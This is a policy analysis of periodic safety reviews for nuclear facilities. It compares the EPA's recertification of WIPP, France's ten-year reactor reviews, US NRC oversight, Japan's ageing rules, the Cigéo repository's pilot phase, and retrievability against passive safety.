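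### Whether the five-year clock still holds

DOE's next recertification application was due in March 2024. In May 2023 DOE asked to count the five years for future applications from the latest completeness finding instead of from the previous application, and the EPA agreed that August. This moved the deadline to 26 November 2026. The EPA was still expecting the application when it updated its page on 29 September 2026.

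The EPA reasoned that DOE needed more time for experiments and for discussions with the agency and the public. The record supports this. In July 2017 the EPA asked DOE for substantial improvements to its next application, which was due only 20 months later. Plutonium experiments can easily take longer than that, and a rushed application would probably have led to another long round of questions.

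The drawback is that the interval between applications is now five years plus the time the EPA takes to determine that the last one is complete. That stage took about two years and eight months in the last cycle, so the current interval is more than seven and a half years. An application missing a lot of information would take longer to complete and so delay the next one. DOE probably does not want to prolong a review, but it should not get more time before its next application by submitting a poor one.

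The interval between decisions could also grow. If the EPA takes as long over the 2026 application as it did over the last two, it will decide in early 2030, nearly eight years after the 2022 decision. In practice, then, decisions no longer come every five years, although the new interval would still be shorter than the ten years usual for reactors.

Three extra years between applications is a modest loss for the long-term models, because salt and brine will not change much in that time and the EPA can still inspect WIPP and question DOE's experiments. The greater risk is that WIPP will change faster than the EPA reassesses it, with new panels and possibly far more plutonium. The EPA could keep most of the benefit of the new schedule by limiting the gap between applications to seven years and requiring an early application before DOE makes a large change to the inventory.

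## Ten-year safety reviews of reactors

Recertification holds WIPP to the standard under which the EPA first approved it. By contrast, according to the NRC, most countries with nuclear reactors require a periodic safety review, usually every ten years, in which the operator compares the whole plant with current standards as well as with its original licence. A reactor that has not changed can therefore fall short if standards have risen.

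The main international guide is the IAEA's *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), usually called SSG-25. It is not legally binding, but a 2014 amendment to the European Union's nuclear safety directive requires operators in member states to reassess their installations at least every ten years.

### From 14 subjects to one judgement

SSG-25 divides the work into 14 subjects, called safety factors, and a 2025 draft of the next edition by the IAEA keeps that number. They fall into five groups:

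- the plant itself: its design, the actual condition of its equipment, proof that the equipment can do its job throughout its service life, and ageing;
- the safety analysis: step-by-step studies of set accidents, estimates of how likely accidents are, and hazards such as fire and flood;
- experience: the plant's own safety record, and lessons from other plants and from research;
- management: organisation, procedures, human factors and emergency planning;
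- the environment: the plant's radiological impact.

EPRI's *PSR Safety Factors*, a guide by an American research institute for the power industry, describes how reviewers assess the second factor, the condition of equipment. They establish the state of each important part and check whether the assumptions behind its design will hold until the next review. If they have serious doubts, they propose more inspections, further analysis or a replacement. A global assessment then weighs these proposals together with the results for the other factors, because problems that are tolerable separately can be intolerable in combination. For example, a slightly worn pump might be acceptable until the hazard study shows that a flood would disable its backup.

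### France's fourth reviews

The French utility EDF runs 32 reactors of 900 megawatts and 20 of 1,300 megawatts. The government authorises each for an unlimited period, but the law requires a review every ten years. The fourth review matters more than the earlier ones because the designers of some equipment assumed a service life of 40 years.

Reactors of the same size share a design, so EDF first reviews their common problems in a generic stage, then reviews each reactor separately. The dates below come mainly from EDF's *Rapport annuel sur la mise en œuvre des prescriptions du 4e réexamen* (2026).

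| Step | 900 megawatts | 1,300 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| EDF proposes objectives | September 2013 | July 2017 |
| Regulator responds to the objectives | April 2016 | December 2019 |
| EDF presents its planned upgrades | September 2018 | July 2023 |
| Regulator sets requirements | 23 February 2021 | 1 July 2025 |
| Ten-year outages | 25 of 32 done by the end of 2025 | 2026 to 2034, as planned |
| Last deadline for upgrades | 2036 | 2040 |

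The regulator was called ASN until January 2025, when it merged with most of its technical support institute to form ASNR. The institute had spent about 180,000 hours on the review of the larger reactors.

In the second stage, EDF shuts each reactor down for about five months. It inspects the vessel that holds the fuel, tests the cooling circuit at 20 per cent above its design pressure and installs the first upgrades. EDF then submits a report on that reactor, the public can comment at an inquiry, and ASNR decides whether the reactor needs anything more.

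ASNR's *Décision no 2025-DC-016* (2025) sets the common requirements for the 1,300-megawatt reactors. The table lists some of the main ones. The second deadline is the fourth refuelling outage after the ten-year outage, usually about six years later.

| Upgrade | Purpose | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Thicker concrete below the vessel, and an area where molten fuel can spread and be covered with water | Stop molten fuel from burning through the floor | Ten-year outage |
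| New cooling system for the reactor building | Remove heat after a meltdown without releasing radioactive gas to lower the pressure | Ten-year outage |
| At least 5 per cent spare power from each main emergency generator | Run all the equipment that depends on it | Ten-year outage |
| Second cooling system for the spent fuel pool | Keep the fuel cool if the first system fails | Fourth refuelling outage |
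| Stronger filtered vent | Keep it working after a severe earthquake | Fourth refuelling outage |

EDF identified several hundred modifications and could not install them all in one outage, so the regulator, ASNR, made it do the most important ones first. ASNR also wanted more than EDF had offered in some areas, including thicker concrete.

Some requirements cover changes expected before the next review. For heatwaves, EDF must plan for temperatures that have at most a 1 in 100 chance of being exceeded in any given year, allowing for climate change up to that review.

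### What the reviews achieve, and how long it takes

The French reviews are strong evidence that a periodic review can lead to physical changes in a plant. Subpart F of the Yucca Mountain rule requires only a report after an unwelcome finding, but ASNR's findings lead to work on pumps, pipes and concrete, with deadlines. Completed outages do not measure how much safer the reactors have become, though, and meltdowns are so rare that engineers have to estimate the benefit with models.

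The main weakness is the delay between finding a gap and closing it. The clearest example is the response to the Fukushima accident of March 2011. In 2012 and 2014, ASN ordered a "hardened safety core", equipment that must keep working through earthquakes and floods more extreme than those the plants were designed for. Installation finishes as part of the fourth reviews, and ASNR expects work on the last reactors to continue until 2040, 29 years after the accident.

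Penly 2, for example, started up in 1992 and has a ten-year outage due in 2034. It should receive its last upgrades in about 2040, and its next review would be due about four years later. Reviews of the 900-megawatt reactors already overlap. ASN set the objectives for their fifth review in December 2024, when 11 of the 32 reactors had not finished their fourth ten-year outage. It limited the fifth review to ageing, compliance and climate change, partly because the fourth had already led to so many changes.

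ASN can also extend the deadlines. In October 2023 EDF asked for more time on the 900-megawatt reactors. Its reasons included technical problems, outages rescheduled after it found corrosion cracking in pipes, and a shortage of engineers during overlapping reviews, according to World Nuclear News' *ASN to extend deadline for upgrades to 900 MWe reactors* (2023). EDF also wanted more uniform deadlines, so that its staff would have fewer versions of the plant to deal with. ASN agreed that December.

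ASN had already postponed some deadlines when it issued the original requirements, but said it had done so only where the delay was acceptable for safety. Greenpeace was unconvinced and, according to Chronicle.lu, complained that ASN had published its decision only a month after the public consultation closed, which Greenpeace took as evidence that the consultation was "purely formal". The short gap looks bad, but ASN (2021) says it changed several requirements in response to comments and brought forward the deadlines for some studies.

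Regulators have good reasons not to rush upgrades, since a hurried contractor can install a safety system badly and operators need time to learn to use it. The danger of waiting depends mostly on how much risk the safety shortfall adds. Suppose, using invented risks, that a set of upgrades would halve a yearly meltdown risk of 1 in 100,000 per reactor, and that 20 reactors wait ten years for it. The wait then carries about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a meltdown that the upgrades would have prevented. If the yearly risk were 1 in 1,000, that chance would be about 10 per cent. The same delay could therefore be tolerable for one finding and reckless for another, so the regulator has to judge how dangerous each shortfall is before it sets a deadline.

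Meanwhile, the reactors keep running. ASNR can suspend a reactor at any time if there is serious and imminent danger, and it says EDF must shut down any reactor for which it cannot meet the requirements. But most upgrades address dangers that are fixable and not imminent, so a shutdown would be hard to justify.

France built most of its reactors within about 15 years, and a fault in a shared design could affect many of them at once. The March 2026 presentation *Préparation à une poursuite de fonctionnement des CNPE au-delà de 50 ans* states that the ten-year interval does not give energy planners enough warning of safety problems. ASNR has therefore begun an early review of operation beyond 60 years. Its president, Pierre-Marie Abadie, told AFP that he wanted to spare the authorities a choice between safety and a secure electricity supply, according to La Gazette France's *Nucléaire*. He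 said that ASNR had found no obstacle that EDF lacked the means to address, but that this did not authorise continued operation in advance.

Looking ahead like this is sensible because EDF and the government need years to prepare replacements. But it may also make a later refusal more awkward, since investors and ministers will plan around the favorable early opinion unless they take Abadie's caveat seriously.

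### Continuous oversight in the United States

The United States requires no periodic safety review. The NRC licenses a reactor for up to 40 years and can then renew the licence for up to 20 more. Its 1995 renewal rule focuses on ageing, according to the NRC's *Additional Information on Orientation*. Applicants must show how they will manage the ageing of long-lived parts such as the vessel, cables and buried pipes. While drafting the renewal rules in the early 1990s, the NRC considered but rejected a wider review that would have brought old plants closer to current standards.

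The NRC can still order improvements at any time under its backfit rule. A backfit is a change to a plant, its procedures or its organisation that follows from a new requirement or a new interpretation of an old one. The NRC must impose a backfit if the plant needs it to comply with existing rules or to give the public adequate protection. For any other backfit, the agency must show that the change would substantially increase protection and that the benefit justifies the cost.

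NRC's *Module 11A*, which the agency prepared around 2010 for an international review of its work, argues that this system achieves the same ends as periodic reviews. NRC staff compared their programmes with the IAEA's 14 safety factors and found no significant gaps. Inspectors work at every plant daily, and each plant receives 6,000 to 10,000 hours of inspection a year. By comparison, the French institute's 180,000 hours come to 9,000 per reactor over five years, but those hours were spent on expert analysis and exclude French inspections.

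Under continuous oversight, a regulator can act without waiting for a review date. The US regulator, the NRC, issued new fire protection rules in 1981 after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. However, plants still have to make the changes a new rule requires. After Fukushima, the French regulator, ASN, issued its first requirements quickly, in June 2012, and most of the delay came afterwards.

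A critic can accept all this and still object that inspection mainly checks whether a plant complies with its licence. An inspector may spend 10,000 hours confirming that a plant complies perfectly with a licence that reflects the engineering of 1975. Someone also has to assess whether the licence is good enough. The NRC does this for particular problems as they arise, but operators don't have to do it for the whole plant by any set date.

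The backfit test makes periodic reviews more important. Suppose ten possible upgrades would each cut the risk by 3 per cent. The NRC might reasonably find that none of them is a substantial improvement, although together they would cut the risk by about 26 per cent. The agency could assess them as a package, but a periodic review makes it somebody's job to assemble one. Cost matters in both systems, since the NRC describes one aim of periodic reviews as finding improvements "at justifiable cost".

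The NRC's own paper partly supports the critic, acknowledging that American plants don't have to update their estimates of accident probabilities and that the agency had not historically reviewed international standards. Its evidence of similar results is also limited, because the staff could not readily obtain the operators' reviews and instead read foreign regulators' evaluations and one plant's summary. The staff recommended that the NRC study such findings more systematically, and the agency has since hired Argonne National Laboratory to examine a selection of translated reports.

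The argument for equivalence also depends on the amount of inspection, which can change. World Nuclear News' *US regulator seeks to improve efficiency* describes a later NRC proposal to make inspections less frequent and narrower. On balance, the NRC has shown that it covers much the same subjects as a periodic review, but not that old American plants end up as close to modern standards as French ones.

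### Japan's rules for older reactors

In Japan, an operator that wants to run a reactor for more than 30 years must get a long-term management plan approved every ten years. The rule took effect on 6 June 2025 and applied to 12 of the 14 reactors that had restarted since the post-Fukushima shutdowns, according to JAIF, an industry association. These plans deal with the physical ageing of the plant, much like American licence renewal. Japan dealt with older designs separately, by requiring reactors to meet new safety standards before they could restart.

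The same law relaxed the limit on a reactor's life. Japan previously allowed 40 years of operation, or up to 60 with the approval of its nuclear regulator, the NRA. Operators can now exclude shutdowns they were not responsible for from the 60 years, so a reactor that stood idle for eight years for such reasons could run until it was 68. The economy minister, rather than the NRA, now approves operation beyond 40 years, according to Yomiuri's *Japan's Nuclear Policy Marks Dramatic Shift With New Law*.

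This makes some sense, because neutrons from the fuel do not damage a vessel while the reactor is off, and whether a country needs an old plant is partly a question of energy policy. But concrete and cables keep ageing in an idle plant. As a safeguard, the NRA still has to approve the ageing plan, and it believes it can review plants rigorously beyond 60 years. The arrangement will work if the NRA is willing to reject a plan for a reactor that the minister wants to keep.

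### A rising standard and an old prediction

Performance confirmation tests whether a facility behaves as its operator predicted, while a rising standard requires it to be safe enough given what engineers know now. In 2011 the French reactors could have matched every prediction in their licences, and Fukushima would still have shown that the licence requirements for extreme events were too weak. Comparing readings with the original assumptions would not have revealed this.

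A reactor vessel can also pass the current test even though the original prediction about it was wrong. Suppose engineers predicted that the vessel would use up half of its safety margin in 40 years, but it used up three quarters. It may still pass comfortably if better analysis has since shown that the original margin was larger than necessary. But whatever made the prediction wrong could affect other parts of the plant, and a regulator that checked only the current limit could miss this.

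Current standards are not always stricter than older ones. The NRC revised its rule on the sudden cooling of pressurised vessels after concluding that the 20-year-old analysis behind it was too conservative. Operators may now use a more realistic method, under which American vessels stay within the limits well beyond 40 years. The NRC may well be right, but a plant can sometimes meet current standards when it would have failed an earlier test. French law avoids part of this problem by requiring the operator to check the plant against the rules that already apply to it as well as to reassess its risks.

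A rising standard is most useful when the operator can still change the facility. ASNR used France's newest reactor type, the EPR, as its benchmark, but it accepts that the 1,300-megawatt reactors will remain less safe in some respects. Their building layout is less favourable, their fuel pool buildings have weaker protection, and they have fewer safety systems for handling an accident. EDF can't readily change these features, and changes will be even harder at Onkalo. Its first periodic review, due by 2036, could lead Posiva to improve the canisters it has not yet made, but applying a better design to those already buried would mean digging them out.

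## Reversibility and the pilot phase of France's Cigéo repository

The French government may authorise a deep repository only if later generations can revisit and change earlier decisions about it for at least 100 years, even after waste has gone underground.

The planned repository, Cigéo, would lie about 500 metres down in a layer of clay near Bure, in eastern France. Andra, the national radioactive waste agency, applied to build it in January 2023. It expects to bring in the first waste in about 2050 and to close the site in about 2150. *L’évaluation de la demande d’autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo* (Amblard and Salmon, 2026) assessed the application for the French parliament's office for science and technology. Cigéo would take 83,000 cubic metres of waste. About 10,000 cubic metres are high-level waste, the residue from reprocessed fuel, sealed in glass. The rest is long-lived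 intermediate-level waste, mainly metal parts from fuel and reactors.

### What the law means by reversibility

Article L. 542-10-1 of the Environment Code, which Parliament last rewrote in 2016, defines reversibility as an ability that successive generations must have. They must be able either to continue building and operating the repository in stages, or to reassess earlier choices and manage the waste differently. The article gives four means of achieving this:

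- gradual construction, so that Andra does not commit to the whole repository at once;
- an adaptable design, in case France later needs to bury other waste, such as spent fuel it no longer reprocesses;
- flexible operation, so that Andra can change the pace of deliveries or the order in which it closes tunnels;
- retrievable packages.

Andra must also review how it is applying reversibility at least every five years.

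The definition of reversibility is narrower than the word suggests. Andra has to keep packages retrievable only for a period consistent with its plans for operating and closing the site. Retrieval will become harder as Andra closes each part of the repository, and will end when the whole repository is closed. During the 2016 debate, Senator Ronan Dantec warned that the definition might prove woolly. He had a point, because the article gives later generations a choice but doesn't identify any finding that should make them reconsider.

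A promise of reversibility has already failed in France. StocaMine, an underground store for toxic but non-nuclear waste, opened in an Alsatian potash mine in 1999, and a fire ended deliveries in 2002. According to Amblard and Salmon, nobody could guarantee retrieval, because records of the waste were unreliable, the containers had deteriorated and the tunnels were gradually collapsing. Some of those involved had encouraged the public to think the storage was only temporary.

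Amblard and Salmon conclude that Cigéo avoids StocaMine's mistakes, the worst of which was using an old, weakened mine where mining continued. The distinction is fair for the tunnels, but an operator can keep bad records or accept the wrong waste in any kind of rock, as the burst drum at WIPP showed.

### What Andra will build and test

Cigéo is to start with a pilot industrial phase, whose legal purpose is to strengthen the case that the repository is safe and reversible. According to ASNR's *Avis n° 2025-AV-016 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection* (2025), the regulator's opinion on the application, Andra proposes to count the phase from the decree authorising the repository. The phase would include construction, trials without radioactive waste, start-up tests and then about five years of burying radioactive waste. Amblard and Salmon instead date the pilot phase from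 about 2050, when the first waste arrives.

By then Andra would have built the shafts and sloping access tunnels, four disposal tunnels for intermediate-level waste, a pilot area for high-level waste and several trial seals. Together these works would cover about a fifth of the repository's final underground area. Andra plans to bury six types of intermediate-level package and three types of high-level package that give off little heat. The full inventory contains 80 families of intermediate-level package and 19 of high-level package.

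Andra would practise putting packages in and taking them out. It would also introduce its monitoring system, check its design data against conditions underground and see how the clay responds to the tunnels. Some of the monitoring would take place in "witness" tunnels that stand in for the others. Before Andra digs these tunnels, ASNR wants it to show that they are representative.

### What ASNR accepted and what it still wants

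In its opinion of 25 November 2025, ASNR accepted that Andra knew enough about the clay, the cement materials and the waste packages for this stage. It found that the planned repository would contain the waste well after closure, even under very pessimistic assumptions. Several parts of the safety case still needed work, but none of the gaps ruled out authorising the repository.

ASNR also found reasonable assurance that Andra would be able to confirm the safety case when it applied to start operating. This finding is a forecast about evidence that Andra may not have for 25 years and, like SSM's early finding on SKB's application, must be confirmed at a later step.

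The most important gap concerns the seals, which have to restrict the movement of water through the tunnels while letting enough gas escape. Andra's design is too preliminary to show that they can do both. ASNR noted that the tunnel layout makes the seals more important than they might have been. Andra calculates that a failed seal would lead to health effects comparable to those of a repository working normally, which is reassuring. But it has yet to justify how many seals it needs, where they should go and how well each must perform.

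Corrosion of the steel lining in the high-level disposal tunnels is another problem. The cement Andra first chose to fill the space around the lining made the steel corrode at a significant rate, and Andra had made limited progress in finding a better mix. Corrosion also affects reversibility, since Andra would have to pull packages back out along those tunnels, which are more than 100 metres long.

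Some of the intermediate-level waste is set in bitumen, which can burn. These packages make up 18 per cent of the inventory, and Andra has not yet fully shown that it could control an extreme fire among them. Andra does not plan to bury any during the pilot phase, and a programme to demonstrate their safety is due to finish in 2029. If the programme does not show that they are safe, the bitumen packages could be excluded without ending the project.

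The law sets no milestones between the decree and the arrival of waste in about 2050, so ASNR proposed some. The table lists some of what ASNR expects from Andra before each one.

| Step | Planned date | What Andra must supply first |
|---|---|---|
| Earthworks | 2028 | Further results on the ground near the surface |
| Shafts and access tunnels | About 2035 | Key quantities to track for each component that protects people, and a way to record the clay's original state |
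| Nuclear buildings on the surface | About 2040 | More evidence on fires and aircraft crashes |
| First disposal tunnels | 2040 to 2045 | A maximum gas pressure, and results from trial tunnels for high-level waste |
| First waste | About 2050 | A full safety report and satisfactory answers on the points due by then |

The last step is a true hold point because ASNR has to authorise it. ASNR said only that it could turn other steps into hold points once the government has issued the decree. It should do so at least for the disposal tunnels, because a deadline for submitting a document does not stop Andra from digging if the document is poor.

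### The inquiry and the limit of 6,000 packages

The government had planned a public inquiry for autumn 2026 but brought it forward to run from 18 May to 16 July. France's high committee on nuclear transparency regretted the change, which the government made without consulting the parties involved. The inquiry also overlapped with the work of Amblard and Salmon, who published their report on 18 June and complained that the report came too late to give Parliament a voice in the debate.

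The public sent 3,166 contributions, of which 1,528 supported the project and 1,548 opposed it, according to La Gazette France's *Enquête publique Cigéo*. Boursorama's *Déchets nucléaires* (2026) reported on 14 September that the inquiry commission had given a favourable opinion. The commission's two reservations were that Andra should send its reversibility reviews to Parliament every five years and that the pilot phase should involve at most 6,000 packages and a restricted underground area. The government is expected to issue the decree in 2027, after consulting ASNR and the Conseil d'État, its legal adviser.

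ASNR had instead asked Andra to work out the number of packages from the tests it needed to run. This is compatible with the limit, because the tests determine how many packages Andra needs, while the limit restricts how many it might have to remove if the results are bad. If Andra took five years to bury 6,000 packages and could remove them at the same rate, retrieving them all would also take five years.

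### Who decides after the pilot phase

At the end of the pilot phase, Andra must report on the results, and ASNR and the national board that reviews research on radioactive waste give their opinions. The parliamentary office then assesses the results, in about 2060. The government must present a bill that adapts the conditions for reversibility and takes account of any recommendations from the office. Full operation requires a further authorisation, and Parliament must pass another law before the repository can be closed permanently.

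Until 2016, Parliament had to pass a law before the government could authorise construction. According to Amblard and Salmon, the 2016 law moved Parliament's decision to the end of the pilot phase. Members will therefore vote with results from the actual site, but after most of the initial construction money has been spent. Jean-Michel Romary, a director at the fuel company Orano, told Amblard and Salmon that initial construction would cost 9.7 billion euros, out of a total that the government puts at 37 billion. The sunk investment that makes it hard to refuse Onkalo a licence would be several times as large at Cigéo.

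The bill also doesn't have to include a verdict on the repository, so Parliament could debate how long packages should stay retrievable without having to decide whether the pilot phase had succeeded.

ASNR has pointed out that halting a nuclear facility to make a decision and then restarting it carries risks, and that staff may lose their skills during a long pause. It therefore wants preparations for full operation to begin while the pilot authorisation is still in force. This is sensible engineering, but it could leave little time between the last results and the decision. Andra could reduce the problem by continuing to train staff on packages without radioactive contents while Parliament and ASNR study the report.

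### Would any result end the project?

Andra has given ASNR a document setting out objectives and success criteria for the pilot phase. ASNR called them generally satisfactory but preliminary, and said Andra must make them more precise. ASNR summarises them as aims such as gaining operating experience, testing the flexibility of operations and carrying out retrieval tests. Andra could meet all of these whatever the tests showed, and none identifies a result that would end the project.

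A retrieval criterion that Andra could fail might require its robots to remove 50 packages from a tunnel after four years there, with no more than one getting stuck. ASNR would choose the packages. These numbers are invented, and engineers would have to choose better ones.

The closest thing to a real limit is the one proposed for gas pressure. Corroding metal and irradiated waste produce hydrogen, and under very pessimistic assumptions Andra's model gives pressures close to the level that would fracture the clay on a large scale. ASNR wants Andra to set a maximum pressure safely below that level before it digs the first disposal tunnels, and to test the strength of the rock as it builds. A finding that the rock is weak could then contradict the safety case in a way that Andra could not easily explain away. However, the tests would not measure the highest gas pressure, which would develop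 after closure, so Andra would still have to estimate it with the model.

The main argument against setting failure criteria in advance is that France has nowhere better to put the waste. A committee that examined the alternatives reported in March 2026 that none was realistic. If a fixed rule ended the project, the waste would stay in surface stores. A limit set today might also seem unreasonable by 2055, when engineers will know far more.

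This is a good argument against a rule that would cancel Cigéo automatically. But failing a criterion could have a lesser consequence, such as a new seal design, the exclusion of one type of waste or a halt to deliveries until ASNR has examined the fault. Andra also does not need to set the numbers now. Amblard and Salmon recommend an extra parliamentary assessment in about 2040, before any waste arrives, which would be a good deadline. Andra and ASNR could still revise the criteria afterwards if they explained each change publicly and made it before seeing the results it affected.

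Precise criteria would also help the public, because a resident can check whether 50 packages came out of a tunnel far more easily than whether Andra has "strengthened" its safety case. In October 2025 ASNR consulted participants in earlier discussions of the project, some of which it had organised with Anccli, the national association of local information committees. They raised concerns about the seals, fires and bitumen waste, and wanted regular public information on whether Andra was keeping its commitments. Members of the local committee at Bure told Amblard and Salmon they were tired of constant consultations on files thousands of pages long.

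### What the pilot phase could miss

The pilot phase should be good at finding common handling mistakes. If Andra buries 6,000 packages without a fault, the 95 per cent upper limit on the fault rate is 3/6,000, or one in 2,000. That limit would still allow about five faults in the next 10,000 packages. The calculation also assumes that later packages resemble the early ones, which stopped being true at WIPP after Los Alamos changed the cat litter it used as an absorbent in its waste drums.

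Local faults in the rock are harder to find. If the clay had one small flaw, equally likely to be anywhere in the final layout, works covering a fifth of the area would have a 20 per cent chance of reaching it. This matters at Cigéo because a geophysical survey in 2010 found deep structures beneath the northern part of the site, where the high-level waste is to go. ASNR requires Andra to investigate the clay above them before it digs the tunnels leading to that area. Gradual construction helps because each new section gives Andra another chance to find a flaw before it puts waste there.

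A pilot phase cannot answer some safety questions. Andra calculates that the dose to people on the surface will peak in 710,000 years, at 0.00052 millisieverts a year. Matthias Niemeyer, a chemist whom the Bure committee hired to check parts of the application, found that Andra's factors for converting contamination into a dose differed from Swiss and German ones by up to eight times. Multiplying the peak dose by eight gives about 0.004 millisieverts, a sixtieth of ASNR's reference value of 0.25, but he warned that other scenarios could become dangerous with the foreign factors. He considered his findings secondary to the overall safety case. Niemeyer recommended an international review, which could show which factors are right, whereas five years of burying waste would not.

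Heat is the most serious omission from the pilot phase, because it will affect the steel, the clay and the gas at the same time. The three types of high-level waste in the pilot phase give off little heat. Amblard and Salmon expect high-level waste to arrive only from 2080, presumably meaning the hotter packages that make up most of that waste. Parliament would therefore vote on the pilot results about 20 years before Andra buried the waste that will heat the clay most. In the meantime, Andra can warm a test tunnel with electric heaters, as scientists did at Grimsel, but ASNR should also make the first hot packages a separate hold point, with its own written predictions and a limit on the number of packages.

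## Retrievability against passive safety

French law requires Andra to keep waste packages retrievable for much of Cigéo's life. Retrievability is the technical ability to remove buried waste, and it makes earlier decisions easier to reverse. But it conflicts with passive safety, which relies on barriers and natural processes and needs no maintenance or supervision. A repository can be passively safe only once it is sealed, and sealing the tunnels makes mistakes harder to correct.

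### What happens while the tunnels are open

During construction and operation, air dries out and oxidises part of the rock immediately around a repository, according to NDA's *Geological Disposal Engineered Barrier System Status Report*, a British study. Until the repository is sealed, ventilation also keeps supplying oxygen, which corrodes copper canisters.

The harm from delaying closure depends on the rock. The IAEA warned in a 2009 report that leaving a salt repository open for a long time may lose the benefit of the salt's ability to flow and close around the waste. In soft clay, a long delay may enlarge the zone disturbed by digging. At Yucca Mountain, by contrast, DOE needed a long open period partly to let the hot packages cool.

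Tunnels also need upkeep. British engineers calculated that they could keep one proposed repository open for about 100 years with suitable design and routine maintenance. To keep it open longer, they would dig extra vaults, move the waste into them, refurbish the empty ones and repeat as needed. Each move would expose workers to radiation and mining accidents. The IAEA points out that these risks could exceed the long-term risk to the public from a sealed repository.

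The worst outcome is that nobody ever seals the repository. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) warned in a 2001 report that respect for law can decline within a few decades, especially during war or economic trouble. Abandoned tunnels could then carry groundwater to the waste and contamination away from it. Even a small yearly risk of abandonment adds up over a long delay. At a hypothetical 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance would be about 10 per cent over a century and 26 per cent over 300 years.

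Spent fuel that is easier to retrieve is also easier to steal. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA can end its safeguards on nuclear material only when it judges the material "practicably irrecoverable", so fuel that an operator can readily lift out must stay under safeguards for longer.

Monitoring could violate the rule in Subpart F against damaging the repository if it let water through the barriers along a borehole or sensor cable. The definition of permanent closure in the eCFR also includes sealing the boreholes.

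### The NEA's retrievability scale

NEA's *Reversibility and Retrievability (R&R) for the Deep Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Waste* (2011) contains a six-stage scale showing how retrieval becomes harder as an operator adds barriers. A disposal cell is the hole, tunnel or chamber that holds the waste packages.

| Stage | Where the waste is | How to get it out | Human control that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
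| 1 | In a store, before disposal | Remove it as the store's design intends | Full management and guarding |
| 2 | In an open disposal cell | Reverse the steps that put it there | Management and monitoring of the cell and repository |
| 3 | In a filled or sealed cell | Prepare the site underground, then reopen the cell | Upkeep of the access tunnels, and perhaps monitoring of the cell |
| 4 | In a sealed zone, with its access tunnels filled | Dig out the tunnels again | Guarding, detailed records and perhaps monitoring |
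| 5 | In a closed repository | Dig new access from the surface, and perhaps build new facilities | Records, environmental checks and safeguards |
| 6 | In decaying packages, in the distant future | Mine it | Site markers or other ways to preserve knowledge |

The scale doesn't include prices, but retrieval costs more at each stage because every added barrier is in the way. At Onkalo, for example, Posiva would have to remove the clay that keeps water away from a canister before it could lift the canister.

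Packages move through the stages at different paces. At Onkalo, clay will surround each canister soon after it is placed in its hole, so the canister will spend little time at stage 2. At Yucca Mountain, DOE planned to leave the disposal tunnels unfilled even at closure, so a package would go almost directly from stage 2 to stage 5.

An operator can also make retrieval easier without keeping the tunnels open, for example by using longer-lasting containers or a filling that is easier to dig out. In tests of retrieval methods, a team at Äspö practised removing rings of clay in 2006, and engineers in a European project pulled a package out of a simulated disposal cell in France in 2008. These tests are good evidence that the machinery can work, but weaker evidence that it would work after a century of heat and corrosion.

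The NEA says no operator should bury waste unless the long-term safety case holds without retrieval. This is the right rule, because otherwise an operator could excuse a weak barrier by promising to retrieve the waste later. Retrieving more than a few packages would also need a new licence and somewhere to put them.

As of 2001, the NEA had found no circumstances in which an operator would need to retrieve waste urgently. If that is true of a well-built repository, slow and expensive retrieval may be good enough, and the case for keeping the tunnels open is weaker.

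### How long the rules keep retrieval possible

In the United States, section 63.111(e) (eCFR, *Performance objectives for the geologic repository operations area through permanent closure*) requires DOE to design the repository so that DOE could begin removing any or all of the waste at any time up to 50 years after the first waste goes in. Removal may take about as long as building and filling the repository did.

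The 50-year retrieval period starts with the first package, so the last one has less time in which it can be retrieved. If DOE took 50 years to fill the repository, as in the NRC's example, the period would end just as the last package arrived. The section also requires that retrieval remain possible until the NRC has reviewed the results of performance confirmation, so the NRC would presumably use its power to set a longer period.

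If DOE took 10 years to build the repository and 50 to fill it, a retrieval that began in year 49 could continue until about year 109. The rule also allows the NRC to approve closure before the 50-year retrievability period ends, so the period is a design requirement and does not oblige anyone to keep the tunnels open that long.

In Switzerland, Nagra's *We do not expect the need to retrieve the radioactive waste* also gives a figure of 50 years, but for a monitoring phase before Nagra fills the shafts. If that phase begins when the last package is in place, every package will remain accessible for at least 50 years. Nagra expects retrieval to remain possible after closure, though more complicated.

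Other countries leave the date more open. In 2009, the IAEA described Canada's plan as keeping spent fuel retrievable until a later generation decides to close the repository. In Britain, the government's advisory committee, CoRWM, wants disposal as soon as practicable without losing public confidence, according to its *Retrievability considerations for geological disposal*.

A fixed period, such as 50 years, gives engineers a definite requirement to design for, but the rock does not change when the period ends. An open-ended plan can follow the evidence, but it also makes it easy for each government to leave the decision to the next.

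### Asse II and StocaMine

Asse II is a former salt mine in Lower Saxony that holds about 126,000 drums of radioactive waste from the 1960s and 1970s. It is a severe test of the NEA's view that buried waste remains retrievable if people are willing to pay for it.

The mine was in poor condition for a repository. Miners had cut salt to within a few metres of the overlying rock, according to BGE (2025), the federal company that now runs the site. Groundwater gets in and dissolves the salt, and BGE has to catch the brine before it reaches the waste. ARL, a German research academy for spatial planning, notes that the amount of brine and its path can change. If it flowed into the waste chambers, the risk of contamination would rise considerably, and the consequences for retrieval would be hard to predict.

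BGE plans to build a separate retrieval mine beside the old one to get the drums out. It will need a new shaft, about 4.7 kilometres of new tunnels and the removal of about 250,000 cubic metres of salt (BGE, *Planungsstand zur Errichtung Schacht Asse 5*, 2026), or roughly two cubic metres per drum.

Until spring 2026, BGE said retrieval would begin in 2033. It then announced that underground work on the retrieval mine could start only after it had finished the new shaft and its hoist (*Construction of Asse 5 shaft pushes back retrieval*, 2026). Azernews' *Start of radioactive waste removal from Germany’s Asse mine postponed indefinitely* (2026), citing Der Spiegel, reported that BGE could not give a precise new date.

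In 2011 a German newspaper put the cost of retrieval at 2 billion euros, excluding closure of the mine and final disposal of the waste. The environment ministry did not confirm the figure, according to Junge Welt's *Asse* (2011). A paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament, gives BGE's later estimate for the preparations alone as about 4.7 billion euros, give or take 30 per cent. This includes keeping the old mine open and preparing for emergencies, and comes to about 37,000 euros a drum.

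Germany has not abandoned retrieval. In its *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, Lower Saxony's environment ministry insists that nobody may call retrieval into question. But it also describes the application that BGE submitted in June 2025 as incomplete, and asks for a binding, realistic timetable from BGE.

The promise of retrieval at StocaMine, the French toxic waste store, failed partly because the records were unreliable. Good records would not have stopped the tunnels from collapsing, but without them a retrieval crew cannot be sure what it is lifting. Nagra lists careful documentation of the waste among the conditions for successful retrieval.

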